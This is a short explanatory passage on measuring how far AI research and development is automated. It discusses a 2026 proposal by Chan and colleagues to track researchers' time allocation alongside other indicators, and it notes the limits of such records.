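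How researchers divide their time, shown in the last column of the table, may help tell these cases apart. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies record this, alongside measures such as staff numbers, the use of computing power and errors in AI-written work. If output doubled while the share of researchers' time spent on choosing and judging rose from 40% to 80%, agents would probably be doing mostly checkable work.

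Time records can also be misleading. When experiments become easier to run, researchers may spend longer choosing between them because there are more options, even if agents have become quite good at suggesting which to run. Chan and colleagues think no single measure is enough and recommend tracking several together.
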